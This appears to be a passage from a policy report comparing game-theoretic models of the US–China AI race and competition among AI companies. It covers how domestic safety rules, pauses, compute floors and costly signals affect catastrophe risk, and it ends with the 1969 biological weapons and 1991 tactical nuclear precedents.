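If America has ten times China's computing power and both use it equally well, China would need between 7.6 and 9.1 months to catch up, rather than 12. If chip exports cut that advantage to twofold, China would need six months. Exports on that scale would therefore shorten the catch-up time by roughly two or three months, even if China were still six months behind, while the safety rules would shorten it by about two days.

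Gan then tests policies that hold the follower back. In each case the leader pauses, puts the freed computing power into safety research, and restarts before the follower overtakes it. The percentages are global probabilities of catastrophe.

| Policy | Catch-up time (months) | Longest pause that keeps the lead (months) | Risk with a 12-month pause | Risk with the longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
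| None | 12 | 12.0 | 29% | 29% |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 | 13.4 | 28% | 24% |
| Cut the follower's own research speed by 25% | 13.5 | 13.5 | 28% | 24% |
| Halve diffusion | 14.9 | 15.2 | 25% | 18% |

The cuts to the follower's own research represent chip controls, and the cut to diffusion represents better security against theft and copying. Gan does not consider the drawbacks of these policies or whether they are feasible. Most of the benefit comes from the longer pause, so a government that widens its lead and then races anyway gets little of that benefit.

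Halving diffusion adds the most to the lead in the table, but whether chip controls or security should come first depends on how long the lead is. With a 12-month catch-up time and a six-month lead, a 10% cut in the follower's own research and a 10% cut in diffusion each add about 0.6 months. The cut in research would add twice as much as the cut in diffusion if the lead were eight months, and half as much if it were four. Current estimates of the American lead cover the whole range from four to eight months.

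Some safety rules also slow diffusion. Alexander points out that SB 53, for example, makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead. The simple formula supports this. With the old security and the leader at full speed, the catch-up time is 12 months. If diffusion and the leader's speed both halve, it eventually settles at 13.7 months. But better security at full speed would give 24 months, so the slowdown itself still shortens the catch-up time.

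### When a domestic rule raises global risk

Gan's most important result for judging a national regime is that a rule can make the leader's own AI safer and the world less safe. His model covers a period that starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes the leader 18 months. Using a powerful model carries a risk of catastrophe, and so does training a stronger one, but safety research lowers both risks. Gan tests several rules, including three that the AI Futures Project proposed:

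- A monthly risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the risk below a limit.
- A model lag lets developers use only older models for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Compute floors reserve fixed shares of computing power for customers and for safety research.

If we ignore the follower, the leader's probability of causing a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65% under the ceiling and to 68% under the lag. With the follower racing, the global probability rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under the lag.

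| Leader's policy while the follower races | From leader's AI | From follower's AI | Global risk | Global risk if both run to the end | Shortest catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% | 9.9 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% | 1.5 |
| Model lag | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% | 3.9 |
| Compute floors: 5% research, 25% safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% | 4.5 |
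| Compute floors: 0.85% research, 25% safety | 4% | 64% | 67% | 67% | 0.0 |
| 2.5% research, usual 5% safety | 24% | 33% | 57% | 83% | 2.9 |
| 0.85% research, usual 5% safety | 13% | 59% | 72% | 72% | 0.0 |
| Full-speed research, 25% safety | 41% | 16% | 57% | 99% | 9.9 |
| 12-month pause, freed computing power to safety | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% | 0.0 |
| 12-month pause, all computing power to customers | 53% | 18% | 71% | 96% | 0.0 |

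(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. The leader loses its lead only in the pause that gives all computing power to customers.)

The ceiling and the lag slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most capable. The follower then almost catches up, and nothing limits the risk it takes. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution rises from 13 points to 47, which outweighs the fall in the leader's. The ceiling would therefore look 10 points better on a narrow domestic score but 17 points worse on the global one.

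Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period. This helps because, at full speed, the leader spends about 15 of the 18 months in the lower half of the capability range, while three-quarters of the danger lies in the upper half. The floors also increase safety research. If the leader devotes 5% of its computing power to research and 25% to safety, the global probability is 41%. It is 57% if the leader devotes 2.5% to research and keeps its usual safety effort, or if it raises safety to 25% without slowing down.

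More delay is not always better. If the leader cuts research to 0.85%, roughly the least that keeps it ahead, the period stretches to 47 months and the follower causes nearly all the remaining risk. The result also depends heavily on how the leader uses the computing power it frees. A 12-month pause cuts the global probability to 29% if that power goes into safety research, but only to 71% if it all goes to customers.

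The claim that the ceiling and the lag backfire depends on an assumption in the main results that the first country to reach the end removes the danger from both, for example by using its AI for defence. This makes a late delay especially harmful. If the follower's AI instead stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, neither rule backfires. The ceiling then leaves the global probability at 99%, the lag lowers it from 99% to 97%, and the slowest policies do best.

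Gan also assumes that a month of safety research is worth as much early as late. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late because more capable AI could help with safety research, and that is a reason to favour a risk ceiling. The project would also relax the ceiling if China sped up, whereas Gan assumes the follower never changes its plans in response to the leader.

Most of the numbers are also assumptions. The AI Futures Project offered the 75% and the 18 months as examples, and Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range that starts at 25%. He also assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed, which matters a lot if both countries run to the end. With floors of 7.7% for research and 25% for safety, the global probability is 90%. It falls to 51% if the follower learns at the leader's full-speed rate, and to 35% if the follower keeps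 its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A rule that makes developers publish their safety research could therefore reduce risk from the follower too.

These percentages are too speculative to use in scoring the United States. But an analyst can find out whether a rule would slow developers early or late and what they would do with the spare chips. Gan's results suggest that both matter more than the total delay.

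### China's own testing rules

China has regulated its developers during this competition. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, companies must ask a model thousands of questions on sensitive topics before releasing it to the public, and at least 90% of the answers must be "correct". Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months for approval, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Chinese developers still narrowed the gap with the United States, and by early 2025 DeepSeek had a model good enough that American technology shares lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value.

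Sheehan attributes China's progress mainly to its researchers and the engineering resources of its large companies, and does not claim that the rules helped. The episode is good evidence that a delay of several months need not ruin a country's AI industry, but China might have caught up sooner without the rules. The rules governed public release, so companies could presumably keep training models while they waited.

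The case is weaker evidence about the United States, because a follower recovers from a delay more easily than a leader, which has nobody to copy from. A follower that loses three months has more to copy and moves faster afterwards. In the example with a six-month lead, it would make up half of the lost time in about five months.

Sheehan draws a lesson about regulation from China, which issued narrow rules quickly and revised them as it went, and the lesson also applies to leading countries. Chinese officials understood little about the technology when they began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022, but years of frequent meetings have streamlined enforcement. A new testing rule may therefore cause less delay as the regulator gains experience.

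### Whether leads leak too fast to protect

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that an AI lead is hardly worth protecting at the expense of safety because knowledge spreads so fast. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before it answers. It revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later. Companies can also train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

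Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, citing stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both depend on factories and on know-how that is hard to write down. This suggests that the United States can protect its lead in chips more easily than its lead in training methods, which fits Alexander's view that chip exports matter more than safety rules.

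A safety rule also shrinks the lead less when the leader's progress diffuses to the follower faster. In the example above, a rule that slows the leader by 0.1 units a month eventually shrinks the lead by 0.75 units. If diffusion were three times as fast, the same rule would shrink it by only 0.25 units, because much of the progress the leader would have made without the rule would have reached the follower anyway.

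Even a lead of a few months can be valuable. Anthropic gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws.

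The value of a short lead depends most on how fast AI improves. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to keep a rival that is a few months behind from falling much further back. In Gan's scenario, AI crosses the upper half of the capability range in about three months, so a country with a four-month lead could reach the top before its rival entered that half. Anyone who expects such fast progress has good reason to fear a month's delay, but also to want one, since three months is very little time to find out whether such systems are safe.

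## When it pays a rival to race and when to hold back

In Gan's model of the American lead, the follower never changes its plans. A real rival might speed up when the leading country slows down because it sees a chance to win, or it might slow down too because it has less to fear. This reaction is R in the sum of channels, and it can determine whether a domestic safety rule makes the world safer or more dangerous.

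Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early and influential model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. Being careful makes a disaster less likely but slows the team down.

A simplified version with two teams shows how much the outcome depends on the rival. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead in capability, and each team considers defeat as bad as a disaster. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win, because the follower couldn't overtake it even with a safety level of 0. The chance of disaster is then 60%.

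Now suppose the leader's government requires a safety level of 0.7. The follower can win with any level below 0.3, so it picks one just below, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the follower's government adopts the same rule, the leader wins and the chance falls to 30%. The same law raises the risk by 10 points or halves it, depending on what the rival does. (A law requiring a level of 1 would cut the chance to about 40% even without the follower's cooperation, because the follower could then win with a level of almost 0.6.)

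*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points to another result of the 2016 model, that teams are more likely to cause a disaster when they know too much about each other's progress. A team that knows exactly where its rival stands also knows how much safety it has to give up to win.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. A rival will therefore exploit a country that restrains itself. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it fears that the other will. If one country restrains itself, its rival will follow as long as the rival believes the restraint is real.

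*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), works out when a country does better by racing and when it does better by holding back. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first country to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

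Accelerating while the other country holds back raises a country's expected prize by

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If g is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, they are in a trust dilemma, which the RAND report calls a coordination game. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, then g is 1.6. Both countries race if c is 1. If c is 3, each prefers to hold back when it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. The payoffs imply that this probability must be at least g/c, or 53% here.

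A country never gains by holding back alone, however large c is. If its rival accelerates, both countries bear c anyway, so holding back lowers the country's chance of winning without making it safer.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each. Until it arrives, countries earn money from ordinary AI. If they earn more by developing carefully than by racing, they may cooperate even though g is greater than c. The extra earnings per round must exceed (g − c)(1 − p)/p, where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in that round. If g − c is 2, the extra earnings must exceed 0.22 when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and 2 when it has a 50% chance. Countries that hold back today could therefore start racing as AGI gets closer.

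Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the countries are already in a trust dilemma. According to Roussel and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that a race makes both great-power conflict and loss of control more likely, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. Abraham and colleagues say the kind of dilemma depends on what governments believe. If Washington and Beijing both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The two papers agree on much of the logic and differ mainly over how large c is compared with g, which neither measures.

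### When a state would match a pause

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for a state to stop racing. In their model, two states compete to build artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A loss of control harms each state by an amount C, which can be greater than 1.

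A state that wins after racing avoids catastrophe with probability s = 0.85, while a state that wins after pausing always does (s = 1). The expected payoff for state i against state j is

P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

The chance of winning also depends on a parameter σ, which measures how much luck affects who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one side always wins in their formulas. Two equally capable states have even odds if they do the same thing. If one races and the other pauses, the racer wins 68% of the time when σ is 0.2 and 82% when it is 0.1.

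The table gives the payoffs to one of two equal states when W = 1, σ = 0.2 and C = 1. These values make a loss of control as bad as winning is good.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Race | 0.48 | 0.28 |

In this trust dilemma, a state does slightly better to pause if its rival pauses, but it does better to race if its rival races. It loses more by pausing while its rival races than it gains by pausing when its rival does, so it should pause only if it is at least about 70% sure that its rival will too. If C doubles to 2, that threshold falls to 6%.

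Two thresholds therefore matter: the cost at which a state would match a rival's pause, and the higher cost at which it would pause even if the rival raced. The formulas give these values for equal states:

| Winner's advantage W | σ | Cost at which a state matches a pause | Cost at which it pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
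| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Restraint is much harder when luck plays less of a role in who wins, because a state that races is more certain to beat a careful one. It is easier when the winner has a smaller advantage over the loser. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the cost needed to make a state match a pause falls to between a quarter and a half of what it would otherwise be.

The thresholds produce four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

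- Preemption. The cost is below the threshold for matching a pause, and both states race.
- Trust. The cost lies between the two thresholds, so both states may pause or both may race, depending on what they expect of each other.
- Safe harmony. The cost is high enough that both states pause.
- Subversion. One state is ahead and pauses, while the other races to overtake it.

American opponents of regulation fear subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races. Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.2, and the leader would win 75% of the time if both states did the same thing. The leader prefers to pause, whatever the follower does, once C reaches 0.6. The follower has less to lose, so it matches the pause only once C reaches 1.6. At C = 1, the leader pauses and the follower races, which raises the follower's chance of winning from 25% to 41%.

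But the pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe, from 15% if both states race to 6% if only the follower does, because catastrophe then happens only if the follower wins and then loses control. When the states are equal, one state's pause lowers the chance less, to 10% when σ is 0.2 and to 12% when σ is 0.1. One-sided restraint can never raise the risk in this model because a racing state always takes the same 15% risk. It can in the 2016 model because the follower may become more reckless once it has a chance to win.

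For a country that restrains itself first, the range between the two thresholds matters most. If the harm from loss of control is below the lower threshold, an equal rival will take advantage of the restraint. If it is above the upper one, the rival would have paused anyway, so under R the first country deserves no credit for the rival's pause. If the harm is between the two, a rival that sees the first country pause and expects the pause to last will do better by matching it. The states move simultaneously in the model, so this last result needs the added assumption that the rival can observe the restraint before it decides.

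The model also assumes that when both states "pause", one of them still builds superintelligence, perfectly safely, and wins the full prize. A real moratorium would delay the benefits for everyone and might not make the eventual system safe. If the model included these drawbacks, states would have to fear catastrophe more before they agreed to pause.

### Why greater danger might not deter a race

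Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a greater shared danger does nothing to slow a race that has already begun. Two states can each deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. The AGI is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each state loses D. The state that deploys first gets a share 1 − S of the value, and the other gets S. Their expected payoffs are

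Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys when leading is worth more than following. The D term is the same in both lines and cancels out, so the state deploys once V reaches I / ((1 − 2S)π), however bad the catastrophe would be.

For example, let π = 0.8, I = 1, S = 0 and D = 100. With a prize of 10, deploying is worth −13 and letting the rival deploy is worth −20, so the state deploys. If D doubles, the payoffs are −33 and −40, and deploying is still better by 7. Deploying has a positive expected value for the state only if the prize is above 26.25, and for the two states together only if it is above 51.25. Tan calls the range of prizes from 1.25 to 26.25 the suicide region, because a state in it deploys even though it expects to lose. The region widens as D grows.

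This seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues, who find that states hold back once the danger is great enough. The results differ because waiting has different effects in the two models. In Tan's comparison, if one state waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous AGI at the same moment, so waiting never makes anyone safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, no catastrophe follows. If two states are equal and σ = 0.2, the careful one has a 32% chance of beating a racer, and the value of that chance grows with C.

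The two models converge as a careful state's chance of beating an equally capable racer shrinks. At σ = 0.05, that chance is about 5%, and the careful state would pause alone only if losing control were 53 times as bad as winning is good. If it had no chance, C would cancel out, just as D does in Tan's model.

How much a shared danger deters a country thus depends on whether its restraint could prevent the catastrophe. A leader whose rival needs a long time to catch up may be able to make its own system safe before the rival finishes. Two countries that are level and weeks from finishing are closer to Tan's case. Tan expects a leader to go back to weighing pros and cons if it can verify that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. Near the end of the race, however, the same information could lead a lagging country to rush out an unsafe system before it loses for good.

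In Tan's model, the benefit of deploying first also grows if a state thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. The increase is D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities, so the people most afraid of catastrophe may race hardest. Tan says that even a serious accident could therefore speed up the race, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model an accident that made governments more fearful would favour a pause.

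Even in this model, a domestic safety law could reduce a rival's incentive to race, a more hopeful result that Tan does not discuss. Suppose the rival thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and comes to think, because of a strict law, that ours has a 90% chance. With the numbers above, going first was worth 7 more to the rival than following. It is now worth 3 less, so the rival would rather let us deploy. But in the example, defeat is worth zero apart from the risk of catastrophe, and a government that expected the winner to dominate it would value defeat much lower.

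Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs instead of relying on fear. The first is to share the prize, which has much the same effect as lowering W. If the follower gets a quarter of the value, the prize at which states deploy doubles from 1.25 to 2.5. The follower would have to get about 49% for states to wait until deployment is worthwhile for both together. The second is to make each side post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The ideal amount is twice D, and Tan acknowledges that nobody could post that much against global ruin. A government could demand a smaller sum from its own companies, but no authority could readily demand it from a rival state.

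### When competing companies hold back

Companies face a similar choice. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of other American AI companies voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

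In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI, from a standstill (0) to full speed (1), and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g. Whenever the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk may grow as the gap widens. A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

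The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that summarises the danger of racing:

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may both race or both keep pace with safety, and either outcome is stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advanced at 0.8 instead, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the companies would hold back when the dangers were much smaller. A government that pays for safety research could therefore give companies at home and abroad more reason to hold back, if it publishes the results.

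In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle range. Two companies that start level with safety are each about 16% better off if they both keep pace with safety forever than if they race. But a company slightly ahead loses about 1.5% if it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival keeps racing throughout. Each company therefore needs a reason to expect restraint from the other, as the states do in the trust dilemma.

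Greater danger deters these companies, but not the states in Tan's model. The danger comes from the most advanced AI, so a leader that slows down makes both companies safer at least until the rival catches up. Above the upper cutoff, the leader values that safer period more than the lead it gives up.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a company can develop a model for months before anyone sees it, it can cheat and build a large lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, restraint then survives only if the delay is short enough, assuming the danger has an upper limit that is not too high. This seems to conflict with the 2016 finding that knowing a rival's progress is dangerous, but the teams in that model choose only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep watching each other and can retaliate,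 which gives each a reason to hold back. That assumption is more realistic for a race that lasts years, and it supports rules that make developers disclose what their unreleased models can do.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They count only the companies' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so a government that also cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to hold back.

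### One company's restraint and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much less one company can achieve alone than all the companies can together. In its model, three equal companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. The 18-month period and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed are the same as in Gan's model of the American lead.

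Each company gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only a third of the danger it adds. Gan measures this effect with a hurdle, the cut in total hazard needed for a company to accept one more month of delay. (On this scale, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a hazard of 1.39.) A rule that binds all three companies and maximises their joint value has a hurdle of 0.0025 a month. A racing company's hurdle is 0.083, about 33 times as high. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the contest for the prize, and 0.005 from the danger that each company passes on to the others.

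Under the common rule, the companies would use only 0.06% of their computing power to make AI more capable, compared with 50% in the race. The period would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. The next table shows what happens if only one company adopts a low research share and the other two respond.

| Research share | Rivals' share if one company adopts it | Risk if one company adopts it | Risk if all three adopt it |
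|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one company holds back alone, it achieves 27–30% of what the same restraint achieves when it binds every company. That is slightly less than the company's one-third share of the industry, even though its rivals slow down a little.

A company that already expects to win gains less by going faster, so it can slow down and take more care when a competitor does. But the response can depend on the size of the prize. If three evenly matched companies compete for a prize worth less than three times what each keeps regardless of who wins, the other two speed up when one slows slightly. With two evenly matched companies, the other always slows down when one slows slightly.

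A rival that is behind may react differently, because the leader's restraint gives it a better chance of winning. In Gan's formula for a race between two companies, a company with a one-in-four chance of winning will speed up when the leader slows down if the prize is worth less than eight times what the company keeps whether or not it wins. The model describes companies, but the same reasoning gives some reason to expect a lagging country to respond worse to restraint than an equal one.

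National law falls somewhere between one company's restraint and a common rule. American legislation could bind every American developer, so none would have to fear losing the race to a domestic competitor that ignored the rule, but they would all still be competing with Chinese developers. If a country has only one of the world's several frontier developers, a law restraining that developer has much the same effect as the company restraining itself.

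A rule about safety can also affect speed at home. Gan considers a rule that raises the share of computing power every company uses for safety research from 5% to 25%. The companies respond to the lower danger by racing faster, and their research share rises from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited speed. Gan applies this to the White House accord, which lets each company choose its speed. He thinks the accord's audits may reduce risk but expects they won't slow the race.

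In these calculations, catastrophe becomes more likely as competitors are added. With the same total danger at a given research share, the chance is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. A regime that helps new frontier companies enter the market might therefore increase the danger abroad as well as at home, even though customers benefit.

Gan's most surprising result is that companies slow to the coordinated pace, without anyone forcing them, if they all publish their findings about capability as soon as they make them. No company can then get ahead, so speed no longer helps it win the prize. Since they all work from the same frontier, each company's research also affects the danger and the arrival date for all of them in the same proportion, so each makes the same trade-off between the two that a common rule would set.

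Actual open releases fall far short of this ideal. A company that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start, and it can withhold its most valuable research. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read everything. If American companies alone published, they might stop racing each other while Chinese developers caught up faster. Complete openness would end an international race only if developers in both countries practised it, and each side would have to trust the other not to hold anything back.

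These percentages depend on the same kind of assumed inputs as Gan's model of the American lead. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 4%, so coordination removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. He also chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend 50% of their computing power on research, so the model can't be used to estimate how strongly competition drives actual companies. Unlike the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company sets one research share for the whole period and can't react when a rival changes course.

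### From model states to actual governments

None of these models uses evidence on how one government responded to another's AI rules. They show what a state would do if it had certain aims and beliefs, and small changes in the assumptions greatly change the answer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, halving σ quadruples the cost at which a state pauses alone. Nobody can measure σ, and the 15% risk of racing is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers.

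Governments also act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perception is growing, citing opinion polls, open letters by researchers, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and the new government safety institutes. But their examples of government action stop in 2024, before the Trump administration began to withdraw federal safety measures. Polls show voters' fears, which may differ from those of a president or party leadership. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

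The models of states treat each country as a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide companies' choices and can always speed them up. But a president may want a breakthrough before the next election, and a company may want it before its competitor raises more money. Either can keep a country racing when restraint would serve it better. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, in which case the danger would remain even if the winner had been careful.

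Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States cares more about building the most advanced models, while China may care more about spreading AI through its economy. If that is right, China loses less by coming second than it would in a winner-takes-all model, and it would take less fear for China to match American restraint. Their own model can't represent this difference, because it gives both countries the same payoffs and beliefs.

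## What domestic rules signal to rival governments

A safety law can change a rival government's behaviour even if the law doesn't affect either country's laboratories or chips. If Beijing thinks Washington will race whatever China does, it has little reason to hold back, and an American law might change that belief. Any resulting change in China's behaviour belongs under R.

The same law can change other beliefs too. Chinese officials might infer that American experts now consider AI more dangerous, which would favour caution. Or they might infer that an American company has built something powerful enough to need a law, and hurry to catch up. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

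Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, two other contributors to that collection, disagree about what makes a race dangerous. Kreps worries most about a long period in which governments can't tell what their rivals have, so she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. A rule that makes developers disclose what their models can do should appeal to both, since it reduces the uncertainty without speeding up the race.

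### Costly signals

A government cannot prove that it will hold back by saying so, because a government that intended to race would say the same. It needs a costly signal, an act that reveals its intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. The political scientist James Fearon described two kinds in a 1997 article. A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a loss later if it breaks its word, for instance by passing a law that courts will enforce. It sinks costs when it takes a loss immediately, whatever happens afterwards, for instance by dismantling a factory. Fearon was writing about threats, but Andrew Kydd later applied costly signals to how rivals reassure each other.

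A measure convinces a rival that a government is sincere only if a cynical government would lose more by adopting it than it would gain from being trusted. Suppose a government gains 5 if its rival trusts it. If any government that adopts the measure loses 3, a cynical one will adopt it too, and the rival learns nothing. If a sincere government loses 3 and a cynical one loses 10, only the sincere one will adopt it. A testing requirement works this way, because a government that wanted careful testing anyway loses little by it, while one that planned to race gives up its chance of winning.

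Bayes' rule shows how much a rival should learn. If it starts with a probability p that the other government is sincere, and sincere and cynical governments adopt the measure with probabilities h and m, then seeing the measure raises p to

ph / (ph + (1 − p)m)

Suppose Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, and that a sincere Washington would adopt the measure 80% of the time. If a cynical Washington would adopt it 10% of the time, adoption raises Beijing's confidence that Washington is sincere from 50% to 89%. If a cynical Washington would adopt it 70% of the time, that confidence rises only to 53%.

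In one example in the previous section, a state needed to be about 70% sure of its rival's restraint before it would pause. To raise Beijing's confidence from 50% to 70%, a government must choose a measure that a cynical government would adopt no more than 34% of the time. If Beijing starts at 20%, the limit is about 9%. A government therefore needs much better signals to convince distrustful rivals, which are the ones it most wants to reassure.

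Refusing to act is also informative. In the example with the 10% figure, Beijing's confidence would fall from 50% to 18% if Washington declined to adopt the measure.

### Which AI measures a cynical state could imitate

| Measure | How a cynical state could imitate it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Let companies sign and change nothing | Penalties and published audit results |
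| Compute reporting | Collect the reports and keep them secret | Letting the rival check them against chips and electricity use |
| Binding audits | Exempt military and secret projects | Covering those projects, with power to stop them |
| Pause | Stop releases but keep training | Inspecting large data centres |

A voluntary accord is the easiest for a cynical government to imitate because nobody is penalized for breaking it. Compute reporting, which requires developers to tell the government how much computing power they use, is nearly as easy to imitate. It may even help such a government by showing it which companies to enlist in a national project.

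Binding audits constrain a government more effectively, but how much depends on their legal form. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, while repealing a statute takes a majority in Congress. A rival also learns little from audits of commercial models about a secret military programme, which may be what it fears most.

A real pause would be the strongest of these signals, since a racing state would lose more each month, but it would convince a rival only if the rival could see that training had stopped. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards,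 such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would make military AI recognisable. A domestic law could impose such a standard, which would make other domestic rules more credible to foreigners.

### Biological weapons in 1969 and tactical nuclear weapons in 1991

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. By 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat and did not acknowledge the programme until 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

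On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical ones off its ships. He had no agreement from Moscow, though he telephoned Mikhail Gorbachev before the speech. On 5 October, Gorbachev announced matching steps and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

Both sacrifices were small, so their size does not explain the difference. Nixon's advisers thought germs were unreliable weapons that added little to nuclear deterrence. By 1991 the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and short-range missiles in Germany had lost most of their purpose.

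The Soviet Union could see much more easily what the United States had given up in 1991. It could not inspect the warheads, but it knew where many of the units and ships were. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look the same as one that makes weapons, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon when he renounced biological weapons. American intelligence may have encouraged this disbelief. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme.

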